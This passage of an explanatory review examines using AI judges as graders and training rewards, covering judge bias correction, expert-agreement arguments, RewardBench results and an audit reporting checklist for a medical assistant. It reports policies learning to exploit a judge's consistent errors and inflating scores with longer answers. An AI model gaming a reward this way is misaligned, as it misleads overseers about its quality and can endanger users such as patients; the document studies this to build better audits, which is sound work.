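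Arawjo also advises researchers to apply the correction however good the agreement looks. In simulations with biased judges, statistical tests on uncorrected scores often found differences between models that were equally good. For ratings from 1 to 5, this happened most often when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk, but tests using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false alarms about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A likely reason is that random noise hides a small bias, which looks like a real difference between models when the judge has little noise.

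One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses artificial data for which the true effect is known. A new prompt makes an assistant's feedback shorter and improves it by about 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge prefers long answers, so its uncorrected scores show no difference (−0.08 points). The judge's agreement with the human labels is 0.83, so a researcher might accept that result. With 15 labels per condition, the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Rubric training often makes answers longer, so the same bias would make a later checkpoint look better than it is.

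### Can a judge replace experts if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other?

Researchers often justify a judge by comparing it with the differences between experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, five experts checked three kinds of score. The judge's kappa with their combined verdict was between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts, and the paper concludes that this supports using the judge to score the benchmark at scale. Applied to a reward, the argument goes like this:

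1. Experts' grades are the best standard available.
2. The judge disagrees with experts no more than they disagree with one another.
3. The judge's errors therefore do no more harm than another expert's would.
4. The judge can therefore replace the experts.

What an audit result can justify depends partly on who is on the panel. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The same AI judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated. The experts had seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings, so part of the gap may come from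 the procedure. Either way, consistency within a panel doesn't show that its members are rating the right thing.

The second step often rests on an unequal comparison, because researchers tend to compare the judge with a pooled verdict but the experts with one another, as with MedQADE. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks, comparing each human rater with the median of the others. The judge that the original researchers had found best on each benchmark now scored below the human raters overall.

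AI judges still seemed to outperform people on some of the items that people disputed most, but the way researchers select those items can produce this result by itself. Researchers choose items because the raters disagree on them, so the raters' agreement is bound to be low, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage in judging the summaries' content.

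In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. These rates can be compared fairly because both measure agreement with one expert. But the experts compared only ten pairs of research reports, and the interval for the judge's rate ran from 54% to 80%, so the judge may agree with an expert no more often than another expert does.

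Even with a fair comparison, the third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose the judge and a physician each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, and the policy writes 16 bad answers to a question it can't answer. If the judge's errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of accepting at least one of them, and GRPO then makes answers like that one more likely. The judge is wrong about every answer that earns credit here, but a physician reading those same answers would still accept only 10% of them. Training selects for the judge's mistakes and not the physician's, even though their average error rates are the same.

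Averages can also mix easy cases with the ones that matter in training. In Nagl and colleagues' benchmark of German law, the judge's average score was almost the same as the blind reviewers'. The judge also passed a formal test for replacing a human grader, based on the grades of the people who wrote the cases, when the solutions were written by people. It failed that test on solutions written by AI models, which are the only kind a policy writes. This is more a warning than a firm result because AI models wrote only 15 of the solutions.

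AI judges' errors are also more alike than people's. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three AI judges grade analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. Noise in the human grades explains some of this. If 0.09 fairly measures their reliability, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48. The judges' agreement with one another still doesn't show that they are right.

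Nagl describes a similar pattern in a study of the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules did not cover the point and three examiners disagreed, 22 of 26 AI judges gave scores consistent with the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the defensible minority view. If a randomly chosen physician graded each answer, a policy would sometimes earn credit for the minority view, whereas with a single AI judge it might never do so.

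Training then rewards a policy for exploiting the errors that a judge makes consistently. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge agreed with the AI reference panel on 83% of medical verdicts before training, but the policy trained against it still learned to exploit its errors. Nagl reports a related result without any training. Prompts tuned to score well with a strict judge of Swiss law exams fitted that judge's peculiarities, while prompts tuned on a lenient judge worked better with other judges. Arunkumar and colleagues found the opposite when they trained policies against harsh and generous checkers, so a harsh judge isn't always the safer choice.

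Defenders of the argument can reply that experts are noisy too and that no better reference may exist. This reply is strong in law. When 15 or 16 graders marked the same German practice exams, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. He and colleagues doubt that every subjective criterion has one true rating.

Noise in experts' grades is a reason to use more experts, because independent errors average out. Nagl cites a study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Running the same AI judge 17 times would not remove a bias it has on every run. Where competent experts hold different views, rather than making errors, the developer can record the split as a probability.

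Physicians can also be fooled, and a policy trained directly on their grades might learn to fool them. They are valuable in an audit partly because the policy has not been optimized against them. This is another reason to recruit some new physicians for later audits if the developer uses the panel's grades to repair the judge.

### Benchmark builders and developers need different things

A judge that agrees with experts may be good enough for comparing models fairly on a benchmark, but a developer training a model needs a reward that still works after hundreds of steps of optimizing the policy to increase it.

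*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, on questions with known better answers. It then had each model pick the best of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

In reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models, by contrast, a low benchmark score was a rough sign of poor training. But models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. The benchmark's developers call a good score necessary but not sufficient. The benchmark's labels did not come from a specialist panel. For factual questions, for example, two AI models had to agree on which answers were accurate.

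*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A higher score on the original RewardBench did not always give a better policy on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark that an AI model grades. A reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. The medical developer can therefore reasonably use benchmark scores to shortlist judges, but those scores can't replace an audit during training.

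Nagl draws a similar line between uses in law, after reviewing the evidence up to October 2026:

- **Feedback on practice exams** has the strongest support, although nobody has tested whether AI-written feedback improves learning in law.
- **Benchmarks of legal AI** also have good support if legal experts write the rubric and check the judge.
- **A second reader for graded exams** is plausible but has had very little testing. On American exams, a review of the largest differences between a professor and a model found errors by both.
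- **Grading for credit without an examiner** has no study that validates it, and German law requires an examiner to evaluate every script personally.

The review doesn't rate the use of a judge as a reward. That use most resembles grading without an examiner, with the added problem that the model being trained makes thousands of attempts and learns from every grade. Nagl works on rubric judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review towards them, which makes Nagl's caution about unsupervised grading more convincing.

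Nagl also recommends recalibrating whenever the judge model changes, because model updates have shifted judges' severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer who rents a judge from another company should therefore keep the same version for the whole run. If that isn't possible, the developer should do a new audit whenever the judge is updated, even if the policy hasn't changed.

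### Expert approval is not a patient's outcome

A physician in the audit reads a whole answer and decides whether it is right, but a patient has to find the important part, understand it and act on it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one trained policy wrote 2,165 characters before telling a user to call 911. A physician with a rubric could correctly mark the referral as present, while a frightened patient might stop reading before reaching it.

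That study calls its measure appropriateness rather than clinical utility because an AI model did the grading. Grades from clinicians would have been better evidence of appropriateness, but they would not have established clinical utility either. Similarly, a lawyer's approval of a letter does not establish that it will help the client, who may send it to the wrong court or send it too late.

To show that the assistant is safe to use, the developer has to observe people using it. It could give some volunteers the assistant and others their usual sources of information, then compare how many recognize an emergency and how soon they seek care. The developer would also need a way to learn about harm after release, since rare accidents may not occur in a study of a few hundred people. But if physicians find dangerous advice in the model's answers, the audit is enough to show, without a trial,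 that the developer should not release it.

### What a published audit should report

Arawjo offers a checklist for studies that combine human and AI grading. It asks for the judge's exact version and prompt, the sampling method, the recruitment of the human graders, their agreement with one another and the correction used. An audit during training needs several more items. The entries below use the medical developer's running example, with ten physicians and a simple random sample:

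| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and checkpoint | Step 400 of a 500-step run |
| Judge | Exact version, prompt and settings, unchanged since step 1 |
| Reference | Ten physicians, with their specialties, countries and employer. No AI model graded for them |
| Sample | 150 answers drawn at random from 10,000, with all 20 criteria checked in each |
| Blinding | Physicians did not know the judge's verdicts or the checkpoint |
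| Primary result | Physicians rejected 15% of the judge's credits (95% interval 10.7–19.3%, limit 20%) |
| Errors in the other direction | Physicians accepted 7.5% of the criteria that the judge had rejected |
| Emergency rule | No missing referrals in 60 credited answers, so the true rate is probably below 5% |
| Agreement | Judge and physicians agreed on 88% of criteria (kappa 0.76). Agreement between physicians, measured on a shared set in the same way |
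| Changes after grading | The rate before and after appeals, with the number of verdicts reviewed in each direction |
| Planted errors | The judge passed 42 of 60 tests, which do not count towards the error rate |
| Claim | The judge was good enough as a reward up to step 400. The audit did not study patients' outcomes |

If the developer sampled some groups of answers at higher rates, it should also publish the inclusion probabilities, the weighted rate and the separate rate for top-scoring answers. The report should cover every audit of the run, including failed ones, because a reader who sees only the last result can't tell whether the judge passed the first time or after four repairs.

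The developer should also publish some of the graded answers with the physicians' reasons, after removing anything that could identify a patient. MiniMax printed four of its re-graded proofs, so readers can spot the expert judge's mistakes.
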